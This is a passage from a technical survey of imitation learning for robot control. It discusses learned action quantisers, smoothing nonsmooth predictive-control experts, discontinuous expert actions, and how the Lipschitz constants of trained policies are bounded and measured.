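Cao and Xie prove that a small average error is not enough for a learned quantiser. Their system is $f(x,u) = 0.2x + 0.3u$ with the expert $\pi^*(x) = \arctan(x)$. Everything about it is benign: it is stable with or without the expert, the expert is 1-Lipschitz, and the starting states follow a bell curve, so the demonstrations have a density. The cost of a step is the distance between the executed action and $\arctan(x)$. The trouble comes from how the quantiser decodes the actions in three narrow ranges of states. With one choice of numbers that fits their construction:

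| State | Expert's action | Decoded action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0007 to 0.0007 | about 0 | 0.0043 | about 0.0013 |
| 0.0008 to 0.0018 | about 0.001 | 1 | about 0.3003 |
| 0.30016 to 0.30036 | 0.29 | −0.19 | just under 0.0018 |

The error is below 0.001 for all other states. The expert's state roughly halves at every step, so it crosses the second range at most twice and almost never hits the third. The average quantisation error on the expert's states is about 0.005 over runs of 1,000 steps.

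The quantised expert itself fails, even though it represents a learner with unlimited data that makes no mistakes. A run that starts at a negative state drifts into the first range within about 13 steps. The decoded actions then carry it to the second range and on to the third, and it alternates between those two forever. The average cost is 0.74 per step, roughly 150 times the quantisation error on the demonstrations. Adding a very small amount of Gaussian noise to the dynamics does not fix this. The cost per step then falls only as $1/|\log\varepsilon_q|$, so reducing the quantisation error from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ only halves the bound.

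Cao and Xie designed this quantiser by hand to fail, and nobody has shown that training produces one like it, but the weakness it exploits is real. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) finds that policies that generate tokens one at a time routinely produce sequences absent from the encoded demonstrations, and that the standard training objectives do not control how much a wrong token changes the action.

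Experiments so far favour bins, in line with the theory. Yi and colleagues compared token policies with continuous ones in simulation and on real robots. None of the alternative quantisers they tried beat their best policy with uniform bins, which refines its tokens over several passes. On the RoboCasa benchmark of household tasks, this kind of policy succeeded in 53.9 per cent of runs, compared with 52.7 per cent for its continuous counterpart and 38.8 per cent for a regression policy. A policy that predicted all tokens in one pass succeeded in 27.1 per cent, rising to 49.2 per cent with a technique that sharpens its distributions. Yi and colleagues trace the difficulty to predicting tokens independently, which can combine the first half of one plan with the second half of another, rather than to rounding. They also found that the network learned similar internal representations for neighbouring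 bins, although nothing in the token format marks them as neighbours. Success rates do not measure continuity, so these results support the preference for bins but do not test Cao and Xie's reason for it.

### Choosing actions from a simulated state

Cao and Xie also offer a way to avoid the smoothness requirement. The learner fits both the policy and a model that predicts the next state from the current state and token. At execution, it observes only the starting state, simulates the whole run with the policy and the model, and then performs the resulting actions on the real machine.

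This avoids the trap because the model learned from transitions in which the expert's true action was executed, so in simulation the state keeps halving as it did for the expert. The simulated run passes through the second range once or twice, and each time the real machine receives the action 1 and jumps by 0.3. The system then shrinks the jump to a fifth of its size at every step. The jump is never part of the policy's input, so the third range has no effect.

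If the model class $\mathcal M$ contains the true transitions and the system is exponentially stable in open loop, then up to constants

$$\text{execution error} \lesssim H\left[\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta) + \ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}} + \varepsilon_q\right].$$

In the example with 200 steps and 512 bins, the quantisation term drops from 78 to 0.4. As with shorter action chunks, however, the machine cannot react to anything unexpected within a chunk, and the whole run is now one chunk. Predicting 200 steps ahead is also hard, and $|\mathcal M|$ may grow with the horizon. Cao and Xie suggest simulating over shorter stretches, which would bring the method close to the chunked policies with an internal model that Zhang and colleagues analysed.

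### How much of the error is unavoidable

Some of this error no method can remove. For deterministic experts, Cao and Xie prove a lower bound of order

$$H\left(\frac1n + \varepsilon_q\right),$$

and for random experts that need not be optimal, one of order $H(1/\sqrt n + \varepsilon_q)$, which holds with probability at least $1/8$.

Both parts come from systems in which the first action fixes the state for the rest of the run. For the first part, let one starting state occur with probability $1/(3n)$. It is missing from all $n$ demonstrations about 72 per cent of the time, and a wrong guess there adds a loss proportional to $H$. For the second part, take two experts whose first actions, 0 and $\varepsilon_q$, fall in the same bin. Their tokens are identical, so for one of them any learner is off by at least $\varepsilon_q/2$ at every step.

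The lower bounds apply to learners that fit the rule for each step using only data up to that step, so they do not cover a single network trained on all steps at once. Among the learners they cover, the simulated-state method has the best possible dependence on $\varepsilon_q$. For ordinary policies that respond to the real state, the upper bound for random experts is $H^2\varepsilon_q$ and the lower bound is $H\varepsilon_q$. Cao and Xie attribute the extra factor of $H$ to relying on total-variation continuity away from the expert's path, but they do not show that it is unavoidable for such policies.

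## Experts that are not smooth: predictive controllers and abrupt choices

Derivative matching and the noise-injection theorem of Zhang and colleagues both assume an $M$-smooth expert, but many experts in robotics are not $M$-smooth. Some are planning programs whose actions have corners where a constraint takes effect, and others switch abruptly between two very different actions.

### Planning again at every step

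*Model-predictive control* (MPC) chooses each action by simulating the next few steps with a model of the dynamics and searching for the sequence of actions that minimises an objective function while keeping all states and actions within set limits. The controller executes only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. The search is often too slow for a fast machine, so engineers train a network to copy its results.

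The driver on the straight road is a very simple case. Suppose the planner looks one step ahead and minimises $(x+u)^2 + u^2$, with $u$ limited to between $-1$ and $1$. Without the limit, setting the derivative to zero gives $u = -0.5x$, the driver's usual rule. With it, the best action is $-kx$ clipped to $[-1, 1]$, with $k = 0.5$:

$$\pi^*(x) = \max\big(-1,\ \min(1,\ -0.5x)\big).$$

This policy has $L = 0.5$, but its slope jumps from $-0.5$ to 0 at an offset of two metres, so it has no finite $M$.

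Planning further ahead gives a predictive controller's policy more corners. Bemporad, Morari, Dua and Pistikopoulos proved in 2002 that with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and linear limits, the action is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the state (each piece may include a constant). As long as the same limits bind, the best plan solves a fixed set of equations that are linear in both the plan and the state. When a different set of limits binds, the equations change and a new piece begins. *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with only a position and a velocity, where a ten-step plan produces 261 pieces. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the length of the plan and the number of components.

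An expert whose policy has a corner can still be easy to copy. Suppose an imitator of the clipped driver never steers by more than 0.99. Its action is wrong by at most 0.01, and it drives almost identically. But between offsets of 1.98 and 2 metres, its slope is 0 while the expert's is $-0.5$. That derivative error of 0.5 equals $1/G$ for this driver's usual gain of 2, so the derivative-matching argument gives no guarantee. Pfrommer and colleagues are concerned about a worse case, in which the imitator misses a change of piece altogether and the loop becomes unstable.

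### What it costs to round off a corner

One remedy is to smooth the expert before recording it, which changes its actions. Take the function $a|x|$, and let $g$ be any smooth function within $\varepsilon$ of it. At $x = \pm 3\varepsilon/a$ the original equals $3\varepsilon$, so $g$ is at least $2\varepsilon$ there, and at zero it is at most $\varepsilon$. Its slope must therefore reach $-a/3$ on the left and $a/3$ on the right, within a distance of $6\varepsilon/a$. Dividing the change in slope by the distance gives

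$$M \ge \frac{a^2}{9\varepsilon}.$$

The driver's corner has this shape with $a = 0.25$, once we subtract a straight line. Keeping the smoothed action within 0.01 of the original requires $M \ge 0.69$, and keeping it within 0.001 requires $M \ge 6.9$. Derivative matching tolerates an action error proportional to $1/M$, so the closer the smoothed expert is to the original, the more accurately the imitator must match it.

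*Randomised smoothing* replaces the action at $x$ with the expert's average action over random displacements of $x$. It achieves the best possible trade-off up to a constant, but it does not account for what the actions are meant to achieve. Pfrommer and colleagues give the example $f(x,u) = 2x + u$, with an expert that plays $-2x$ clipped to $[-1, 1]$. Smoothing with Gaussian displacements of standard deviation 1 changes the expert's slope at zero from $-2$ to about $-0.77$. Small offsets then grow by about 23 per cent per step, whereas the original expert removes them in one step.

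### A barrier in place of a limit

*Barrier MPC* removes the hard limits and adds a penalty to the cost that rises to infinity as the plan approaches them. For the driver, the planner now minimises

$$(x+u)^2 + u^2 - \eta\log(1-u^2),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the barrier. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x = -u\left(2 + \frac{\eta}{1-u^2}\right).$$

Close to the centre of the lane, this is almost the old rule if $\eta$ is small. Far from the centre, the action approaches $\pm1$ without reaching it. The curve bends most near the old corner:

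| Barrier strength $\eta$ | Largest change in the action | $M$ | Slope at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 12.5 | −0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 1.25 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.10 | −0.33 |

For small $\eta$, the largest change in the action is about $\sqrt\eta/2$ and $M$ is about $1/(8\sqrt\eta)$. Their product is about nine times the smallest product any smoothing method could achieve. Smoothing raises the planned cost only slightly, from 2 to about 2.005 at $\eta = 0.01$ and an offset of two metres.

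Pfrommer and colleagues prove general versions of these results for linear systems. The smoothed plan differs from the original by at most order $\sqrt\eta$, and its cost is higher by at most order $\eta$. Its slope is a weighted average of the slopes that belong to different sets of binding limits, so $L$ has a bound that does not depend on $\eta$. For $M$ the bound is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\eta + s^2} - s},$$

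where $s$ measures how far the limits push the plan from the one the controller would choose without them. At $s = 0$ this is $1/\sqrt\eta$, but where the limits bind strongly it grows like $2s/\eta$. It matches the unavoidable trade-off along one direction in the space of plans, and Pfrommer and colleagues claim optimality only for that direction.

With a finite $M$, the TaSIL guarantee applies to the smoothed expert. The number of demonstrations it requires grows like $1/\sqrt\eta$ or $1/\eta$, depending on the direction. The weak point is the stability assumption. Earlier work shows that barrier MPC, with suitable costs and limits, brings the state back to rest despite disturbances. Imitation needs the incremental version, which compares two runs, and the lemma that supplies it allows a gain as large as

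$$\big(1 + L_x + (1+L)L_u\big)^H.$$

For the car over 20 steps this is $3.5^{20}$, or about 76 billion, although the unclipped driver's true gain is 2. The theorem is informative only if someone can establish a much smaller gain another way.

Using the 261-piece system, Pfrommer and colleagues recorded 20 or 50 runs of 20 steps from each smoothed expert and trained small networks with a smooth activation function to imitate it, using five random seeds. At equal smoothness, imitators of the barrier expert stayed much closer to their expert than imitators of the randomly smoothed expert did to theirs. The gap was widest under heavy smoothing, where copying the randomly smoothed expert led to instability. The barrier expert still brought the state to rest when $\eta$ was large, and it became easier to copy as $\eta$ increased. The imitators' errors were measured against the smoothed expert,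 so they do not show which $\eta$ performs best on the original task.

The theory covers linear systems, but the technique is used more widely. *Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses barriers to compute derivatives for nonlinear planners at points where the binding limits change. In an example from *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (2026), gradient descent on a planner's cost weight stalled at such points when there was little or no smoothing. With enough smoothing, it reached the right weight from both starting values.

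### Keeping the corners and allowing for errors

Another option is to keep the expert's corners and make the expert robust to the imitator's mistakes. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, first choose a tolerable action error. They tighten the planner's limits so that its plans remain safe under any error of that size, and then sample the expert densely enough to guarantee that the imitator's error stays within it. The guarantee comes from the nearest-demonstration bound, which requires $L$ but not $M$.

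Their main test was a simulated chemical reactor with four state components. The expert's estimated Lipschitz constant was 3.15, and they capped the network's at 3.5. They allowed an action error of 0.05, of which up to 0.01 could come from training, so they needed a sample within $0.04/6.65 \approx 0.006$ of every state. This took 6.4 million samples. Over 16,000 test steps the largest error was 0.0009, more than 50 times smaller than the permitted 0.05, so the bound was very loose. Halving the distance between samples would take about 16 times as many, because the state has four dimensions.

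The tightened limits also shrink the range of states the controller can use. Actions within a plan are fixed in advance, so the allowance has to cover the sum of the errors from all earlier steps, each multiplied by $L_x$ once for every step since it occurred. In a second example, a drone moving vertically, $L_x$ was only 1.05, but over 29 steps the allowance grew to about 62 times its one-step size. This cut the usable range of altitudes by 31 per cent and that of velocities by 37 per cent.

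The proof also requires the nearest sample to lie in the same region of smooth behaviour as the current state. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense sampling alone does not ensure this. The requirement matters most for experts whose actions change abruptly.

### Full power one way, then the other

If a car has to stop at a mark in the shortest possible time, it should accelerate fully and then brake fully. Let the acceleration be limited to between $-1$ and $1$. At speed 1 the car needs a distance of 0.5 to stop, so the best action is $+1$ at 0.51 from the mark and $-1$ at 0.49. A policy that copies both actions needs

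$$L \ge \frac{|1-(-1)|}{0.02} = 100,$$

and since the true switch happens at a single point, the expert has no finite $L$. Engineers call such control *bang-bang*. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that it can also arise when a planner's costs are linear rather than quadratic.

De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, trained a neural network to copy a time-optimal planner for a Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a rotating arm and must swing up and balance. A smooth network needs dense data around the switching points, so they repeatedly ran the network and queried the planner where the network appeared to deviate from the fastest path. The final dataset had 708,312 points.

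Nearby states also received conflicting actions, because the search could return different plans. Squared-error training would average these actions, so De Baecke and colleagues gave more weight to examples with a shorter predicted time to the goal than their neighbours, which reduced failures. The weighting does not resolve conflicts between equally fast plans. The network and the planner both succeeded from 91.5 per cent of 1,000 simulated starts, only the network succeeded from about 4 per cent, and only the planner from about another 4 per cent. The network's median time was 1.62 seconds, compared with 1.35 for the planner.

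### Left or right of an obstacle

The same arithmetic applies when a driver passes an obstacle on the left from one state and on the right from a state 0.02 away. If the actions are $-1$ and $+1$, $L$ must again be at least 100. A continuous deterministic policy that outputs $-1$ at one state and $+1$ at the other must output 0 somewhere between them. Here 0 means driving straight into the obstacle, whereas for the car that stops at a mark it only means coasting for a moment.

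A low Lipschitz constant is harmful here because it widens the danger zone. If the action changes at a constant rate of 100, it lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ over a strip 0.01 wide. With $L$ capped at 10, the strip is 0.1 wide. The policy also cannot fit the two demonstrations, because its actions at those states can differ by at most 0.2, so at least one is wrong by 0.9 or more.

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) points out that data of this kind have two possible explanations. The expert may choose at random between left and right, in which case the correct model is a distribution with two modes. Or the expert may follow a deterministic rule whose action changes quickly with the state, in which case the correct model is a single steep function. Repeated recordings of the same state would show which explanation is true, but robot data rarely include them because observations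 have many components and demonstrations are few.

Sparse data also make the steep function easier to fit. Ten thousand states on an even grid in a unit square are about 0.01 apart, so opposite actions at neighbouring states require an $L$ of about 200. The same number of states in a ten-dimensional unit cube are about 0.4 apart along each axis, so $L = 5$ is enough. Pan and colleagues conclude from tests on robot benchmarks that both regression and generative policies learn the steep function.

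The steep function keeps the car to one choice, whereas a sampler can alternate between left and right from step to step. When the car is slightly to the left, the function steers it left, so the next state is further left. This feedback drives nearby runs apart, which is a fault under the stability theory. If both sides are equally good, distance from the expert's path is a poor measure of error, and the run's objective value is a better one.

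### Contact with objects

Contact makes the expert's action jump even in a simple problem. Suppose a robot pushes a box towards a mark at distance $x$. Friction holds the box still unless the push $u$ exceeds 1, in which case the box moves by $u - 1$. The planner minimises the squared remaining distance plus $u^2/3$. At $x = 1$, doing nothing gives a total of 1. A push of 1.5 moves the box by 0.5 and gives $0.25 + 0.75 = 1$, and no other push gives a lower total. The best push is therefore 0 when $x$ is slightly below 1 and about 1.5 when $x$ is slightly above 1.

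The dynamics in this example are continuous with $L_x = L_u = 1$, and the cost is quadratic. The jump arises because friction gives the problem two separate local optima. *Real-Time Algorithms for Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies this effect in systems that switch between modes, as when a hand makes or breaks contact. It identifies conditions under which the planned action must jump when the mode sequence changes.

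Smoothing does not help much with a jump, because a continuous policy must differ from the original by at least half the jump's height somewhere. Half the height is 0.75 for the box and 1 for the obstacle. At a corner, a designer can bring the smoothed policy as close to the original as desired by making $\eta$ small.

### Steepness from task to task

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) studies a different map, from tasks to whole controllers. Its result therefore concerns transfer to new tasks, not errors that spread from state to state. For any one task, the controllers it compares are linear in the state, so they have $M = 0$.

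The system is linear, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ plus disturbances, and a matrix $Q$ defines the task by setting how heavily the cost weighs each kind of deviation. The ordinary controller minimises the expected cost. The safe one minimises the worst cost that disturbances of limited total size can cause. Slutzky and colleagues ask how much each controller changes when $Q$ changes a little. As before, generalisation is harder when the controller changes sharply with $Q$, because a learner that knows the right controller for one task can infer less about the controllers for similar tasks.

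They prove that under certain conditions

$$\frac{\text{Lipschitz constant of the safe map}}{\text{Lipschitz constant of the ordinary map}} \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)},$$

where $R$ weighs the cost of actions and $\alpha \le 1$ measures how well the extreme directions of $A$, $B$ and $R$ coincide. With $\alpha = \|B\| = \|R^{-1}\| = 1$, the right side is $1/(6\|A\|)$. It exceeds 1 only if $\|A\|$ is below one sixth, meaning that the uncontrolled system removes more than five sixths of any deviation in a single step. The theorem also requires symmetric matrices that commute, which splits the system into independent one-dimensional ones.

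The simulations suggest the effect is more general. In random systems with four components, the safe map was consistently steeper, even where the conditions failed or the bound was below 1. In systems with ten components, a learner that matched its teacher perfectly on the training tasks had an average error on new tasks of 1,266 with the safe teacher and 14 with the ordinary one. For a simulated quadcopter flying to new targets, the error was 145 with a teacher that avoided forbidden regions, 194 with one that guarded against disturbances and 25 with one that did neither. All three errors were below 1 on the training targets. A language model that learned customer-record tasks showed a smaller gap, with errors on new tasks of 25.9 with the safe teacher and 16.9 with the ordinary one.

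## How smooth trained robot policies are when measured

The theorems in the earlier sections treat the Lipschitz constant $L$ as known, but computing it exactly for a trained network is feasible only if the network is small. For larger networks, researchers derive upper bounds on $L$ from the weights and get lower estimates by running the network at particular states and measuring how much its output changes.

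### Upper bounds from the weights

A simple network alternates linear layers, $x \mapsto Wx + b$, with a fixed nonlinear function such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A linear layer stretches distances by at most $\|W\|$, the spectral norm of its matrix, and a ReLU never stretches them. Stretch factors multiply when one layer feeds the next, so a network with $k$ layers satisfies

$$L \le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_k\|.$$

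This bound is easy to compute and can be very loose. Take the network

$$\hat\pi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

A network can have a first layer that copies $x$ into two units and a last layer that subtracts one unit from the other. Each layer has norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms is 2, but the output is always zero and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. The product equals the true constant only when each layer's input varies in the direction that layer stretches most, and here the last layer cancels the direction in which its input varies.

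Tighter methods keep track of how the layers fit together. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, uses the fact that a ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. If the input to a unit changes by $\Delta z$, its output changes by some $\Delta\phi$ between 0 and $\Delta z$, so $\Delta\phi\,(\Delta z - \Delta\phi) \ge 0$. In the example both units receive $\Delta x$, and a little algebra gives

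$$(\Delta\phi_1 - \Delta\phi_2)^2 = \Delta x^2 - (\Delta x - \Delta\phi_1 - \Delta\phi_2)^2 - 2\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Delta\phi_i(\Delta x - \Delta\phi_i).$$

Everything after $\Delta x^2$ is zero or negative, so the output changes by at most $|\Delta x|$ and the bound falls from 2 to 1. LipSDP finds the best identity of this kind by solving a *semidefinite program*, an optimisation problem over matrices. The bound is still above the true value of 0 because the slope constraints let one unit be active while the other is not, which can't happen when both have the same input.

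Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, applied both methods to a policy that sets heating and cooling targets for eight zones. The network has 84 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and 16 outputs. The product of norms gave an upper bound of 19.767 on the Lipschitz constant, and LipSDP gave 8.298, which is 58 per cent lower. The true constant could be much smaller than 8.298. Both bounds are for a version of the policy retrained to put almost all the weight on comfort. The paper's main energy results come from other networks, and putting more weight on saving energy made the policy steeper.

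Ziadi and colleagues used the bound to certify that the policy keeps every zone between 20 and 26 degrees. The argument resembles the nearest-demonstration bound. If the current state is close to a recorded one, the next temperatures can differ from those that followed the recorded state by at most a buffer of 0.997 degrees. The policy's slope contributed 0.332 degrees of this. With the cruder product bound, the buffer would have been about 1.46 degrees, still below the limit of 3.

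The coverage of the data is less certain than the bound on the network. The covering distance was calculated as the largest gap between any recording and its closest neighbour. If the recordings are at 0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001, that gap is 0.001, yet the state 0.5 is about 0.5 from the nearest recording. The constants of the building's dynamics were also estimated from recorded pairs, which can miss the steepest cases. So the certificate rests on assumptions that the data can't establish, however tight the bound on the network is.

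### Lower estimates from running the network

Any two states give a lower bound on $L$, since by definition

$$L \ge \frac{\|\hat\pi(x') - \hat\pi(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}.$$

This is the *finite-difference* method. If the network is differentiable, one can instead compute the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of derivatives, at many states and take the largest norm. Both methods miss steep regions that contain no sampled states. Suppose a policy switches from steering left to steering right across a strip that covers 2 per cent of the road, and is constant on either side. The probability that a hundred random states all miss the strip is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13 per cent, and the Jacobian estimate is then zero.

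*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the policy's Jacobian to separate the changes of state that affect the action from those that don't. To first order, a change $\Delta$ in the state moves the action by $J(x)\Delta$, which can be zero in some directions and large in others. The Jacobian's norm measures only the largest response. For a car, it might measure the response to a change in speed but not the response to a sideways offset.

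*STEP* (Li, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports both upper and lower numbers for diffusion policies on six manipulation tasks, each with state inputs and with images. These constants describe the denoising network, the part of the policy that predicts the noise in a noisy sequence of actions. They are measured by varying the noisy actions while the observation stays fixed, so they are not values of the policy's $L$ in the state.

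The largest gradients ranged from 55 to 405, on samples of 1,000 or 10,000. The figures computed from the weights ranged from about $10^{2.6}$ to $10^{8.1}$. The weight-based figure was less than twice the gradient estimate for lifting a block with state inputs, but about 330,000 times the estimate for tool hang with images.

The larger figures aren't guaranteed to be upper bounds, though Li and colleagues call them that. They divide the network into four parts, take the largest layer norm in each and multiply the four numbers. A part with two layers of norm 3 can stretch distances ninefold but contributes only 3 to this product. The network also has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and can add to the stretching.

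Their measurements also show how much the sign of an effect matters. A denoising step rescales the noisy sequence $A$ and subtracts a multiple of the predicted noise $\epsilon(A)$. Suppose, with invented coefficients, that the step is $1.01A - 0.02\,\epsilon(A)$ and $\epsilon$ has slope 10. Two sequences that differ by $d$ then differ by $1.01d - 0.2d = 0.81d$ after the step. A Lipschitz bound has to allow for either sign, so it gives $1.21d$. The sufficient condition for convergence in *STEP* has this form, and its first term alone always exceeds 1, so no network can meet it. The errors still shrank at each step, to between 63 and 90 per cent of their previous size. *Ground Your Steps* (2026) likewise argues that a large constant doesn't by itself imply amplification in flow policies, which turn noise into actions along a continuous path, because the sign of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue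 matters. The car's two imitators also differed in the sign of an effect.

### Attention has no global constant

Large robot policies usually contain *self-attention* layers, which replace each element of the input, called a token, with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products between tokens, so the layer gets steeper as its inputs grow.

Three one-dimensional tokens are enough to see this. Let them be $0$, $r$ and $-r$, and let each token's weight on another be proportional to the exponential of their product. The first token gives equal weight to all three, so its output is their mean, zero. Now move it to a small $h$. The weights on $r$ and $-r$ become proportional to $e^{hr}$ and $e^{-hr}$, and the output is approximately

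$$\frac{h + r e^{hr} - r e^{-hr}}{3} \approx \frac{1 + 2r^2}{3}\,h.$$

The slope is 1 for $r = 1$, 67 for $r = 10$ and about 6,700 for $r = 100$. No finite $L$ bounds the slope for every $r$. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved this for standard self-attention and proposed a Lipschitz variant.

Bounding the inputs restores a finite Lipschitz constant, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes, and a robot's cameras and joint sensors have bounded ranges. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews explicit bounds for inputs inside a ball. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves a local bound that grows like $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. It finds growth closer to $n^{1/4}$ when the language models BERT and GPT-2 process real text, though inputs built to be difficult reached the $\sqrt n$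 rate. With 16 times as many tokens, $\sqrt n$ grows fourfold and $n^{1/4}$ twofold.

For imitation, the local constant is more useful than the global one because the tube arguments depend only on how the policy behaves close to the expert's path. A global constant also covers physically impossible states, such as those with the arm inside the table, where a steep policy does no harm.

### Pan and colleagues' measurement

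A popular explanation for the success of flow policies is that computing an action in several passes lets a network represent steeper functions of the state than a regression policy can. Pan and colleagues tested this by measuring local sensitivity near states from the demonstrations.

In theory, extra passes should add little steepness to a policy if the distribution of actions at each state has a single peak and is at least as concentrated as a Gaussian of variance $1/\kappa$ (formally, if it is $\kappa$-log-concave). If the exact flow field is also $L$-Lipschitz in the observation, the action it produces is Lipschitz with constant at most $L\sqrt{1 + 1/\kappa}$, however many passes the policy makes. This bound is $1.41L$ for $\kappa = 1$ and $1.005L$ for a narrow distribution with $\kappa = 100$.

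The measurement has to avoid impossible states. If one adds random numbers to a recorded state, a gripper may end up inside the object it holds, and the policy's response there is irrelevant. Adding noise to an image is no better. Pan and colleagues perturbed the action instead and let the simulator produce the neighbouring state:

1. Select the 100 states in the data where the expert's action is most ambiguous.
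2. At each one, add Gaussian noise $\eta$ to the expert's action, execute it and record the resulting observation. Do this 64 times.
3. Run the policy on each of these observations, and divide the change in its action by $\|\eta\|$.
4. Take the largest of the 64 ratios at each state, then average over the 100 states.

The three tasks were pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), completing four jobs in a simulated kitchen, and hanging a tool on a frame (Tool Hang). The table gives averages over three network architectures with state inputs, and the performance columns also average over the last five training checkpoints.

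| Task | Ratio, regression | Ratio, flow | Performance, regression | Performance, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Kitchen | 14.07 | 12.43 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Tool-Hang | 1.71 | 1.41 | 0.46 | 0.66 |

With images, the ratios were 0.55 for regression and 0.20 for flow on Push-T, and 1.65 and 1.37 on Tool-Hang.

Pan and colleagues checked whether flow policies were steeper than regression policies and found that they were not. Whether they were smoother is less certain. Regression had the higher ratio in all nine pairings of task and architecture, but on Kitchen and Tool-Hang the differences were smaller than the reported spreads. For one architecture on Kitchen, the ratios were 13.47 ± 2.80 for regression and 13.31 ± 4.13 for flow. On Push-T, architecture mattered at least as much as the type of policy, with the three flow policies ranging from 0.22 to 0.82.

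Comparisons between tasks are even less informative. The Kitchen policies had ratios more than eight times those of the Tool-Hang policies but succeeded far more often. The Kitchen task may require a steep policy, since the expert has to switch from one job to another when the state changes slightly.

Pan and colleagues call the ratio a Lipschitz constant, but it differs from $L$. Choosing ambiguous states probably raises it, while averaging over states makes it lower than the maximum. More importantly, it divides by the size of the action noise, whereas $L$ divides by the change in state. For the car with $f(x,u) = x + u$ and slope $-0.5$, an action error of 0.01 changes the state by 0.01 and the next action by 0.005, a ratio of 0.5. If the steering is more sensitive, with $f(x,u) = x + 5u$, the same policy has a ratio of 2.5. So the ratio combines the policy's slope with the system's response,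 much like the product $L_uL$ in the multiplier for error growth.

The published algorithm subtracts the expert's original action from the policy's action one step later, but a finite difference should subtract the policy's own action at the unperturbed next state. If the code also subtracts the expert's action, the ratios include the ordinary change in action from one step to the next and the policy's fitting error.

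### Equal validation loss, unequal success

Pan and colleagues also compared the policies' errors on held-out expert data. On Tool-Hang, regression, flow and a third method they call the minimal iterative policy (MIP) all had the same validation loss, but regression succeeded in 46 per cent of runs, flow in 66 per cent and MIP in an average of about 74 per cent. MIP predicts an action, then feeds it back through the network once to correct it. During training, the second pass receives a noisy version of the expert's action. MIP is deterministic when it runs, so sampling from a distribution can't explain its success.

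Their explanation concerns behaviour off the training data. They perturbed expert runs to reach unfamiliar states and compared each predicted action with the expert's actions at neighbouring states. The score is the size of the part of the prediction that lies outside the space these actions span. Suppose the neighbouring actions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0)$, two speeds in the same direction. The prediction $(0.5, 0)$ scores zero because it is only slower. The prediction $(0.9, 0.1)$ is closer to both neighbours but scores 0.1 because it moves sideways. In a tight insertion, the sideways error may be the one that causes a jam.

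Flow and MIP had lower scores than regression. Adding noise without the second pass did not lower the scores, and a second pass trained without noise did worse than regression at the task itself. The scores come from 32 states on one task, so they are suggestive at best. Pan and colleagues say they don't know why repeated passes should have this effect, and that the effect's value for control is a conjecture.

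In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) had already found that validation loss seemed an unreliable guide to reward. They trained networks to imitate experts controlling simulated walking bodies and tested them on runs of 1,000 steps. They made the learning problem easy, with 1,000 demonstrations, deterministic experts and imitators large enough to represent them. Validation loss fell smoothly during training, but reward swung wildly, sometimes between one weight update and the next.

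They then moved the weights of a good checkpoint by small steps in two directions. The loss changed almost linearly, but the reward jumped erratically. This tests smoothness in the parameters, not in the state. The two are connected through the closed loop, which turns a tiny change in the policy into a large change in the run.

A neutral linear system can produce this effect. Suppose the expert's loop multiplies each deviation by exactly 1, and training noise moves the imitator's slope up or down by 0.01. An imitator that multiplies deviations by 1.01 per step amplifies them about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps, while one that multiplies them by 0.99 shrinks them almost to zero. Both have the same action error and nearly the same $L$. Block and colleagues prove more generally that there are Lipschitz systems and experts for which an imitator whose slope is off by at most $\delta$ has a squared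 loss of order $H\delta^2$ at most, while the lost reward can reach the order of $H(e^{cH\delta} - 1)$ for some constant $c > 0$.

Fresh demonstrations at every training step, larger networks and standard regularisation all failed to remove the swings. Smaller learning rates and larger batches helped but required a lot of computation. The remedy that needed the least computation was a running average of the weights from successive updates, which reduced the swings in every setting and never hurt performance. The size of the swings also depends on the system. In separate checks, Pfrommer found them mild for a planar quadrotor, whose dynamics are smooth, and stronger for diffusion policies on Push-T.

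### Can the measured values go into the theorems?

The plain Lipschitz argument for a stabilising expert needed $L$ below 0.05 when the expert's gain was $G = 10$. Pan and colleagues' ratios are all higher, from 0.20 to 14.07. This does not mean the policies are 4 to 280 times too steep, and the missing change in state is only part of the reason.

Pan and colleagues divide each action component by its standard deviation in the dataset. If a robot's arm command has a standard deviation of 0.5 and its wrist command has a standard deviation of 0.01, an arm error of 0.5 that causes a wrist response of 0.01 has a response-to-error ratio of 0.02 in the original units and 1 after normalisation. The theorem's gain would have to be measured in the same normalised units, separately for each dataset.

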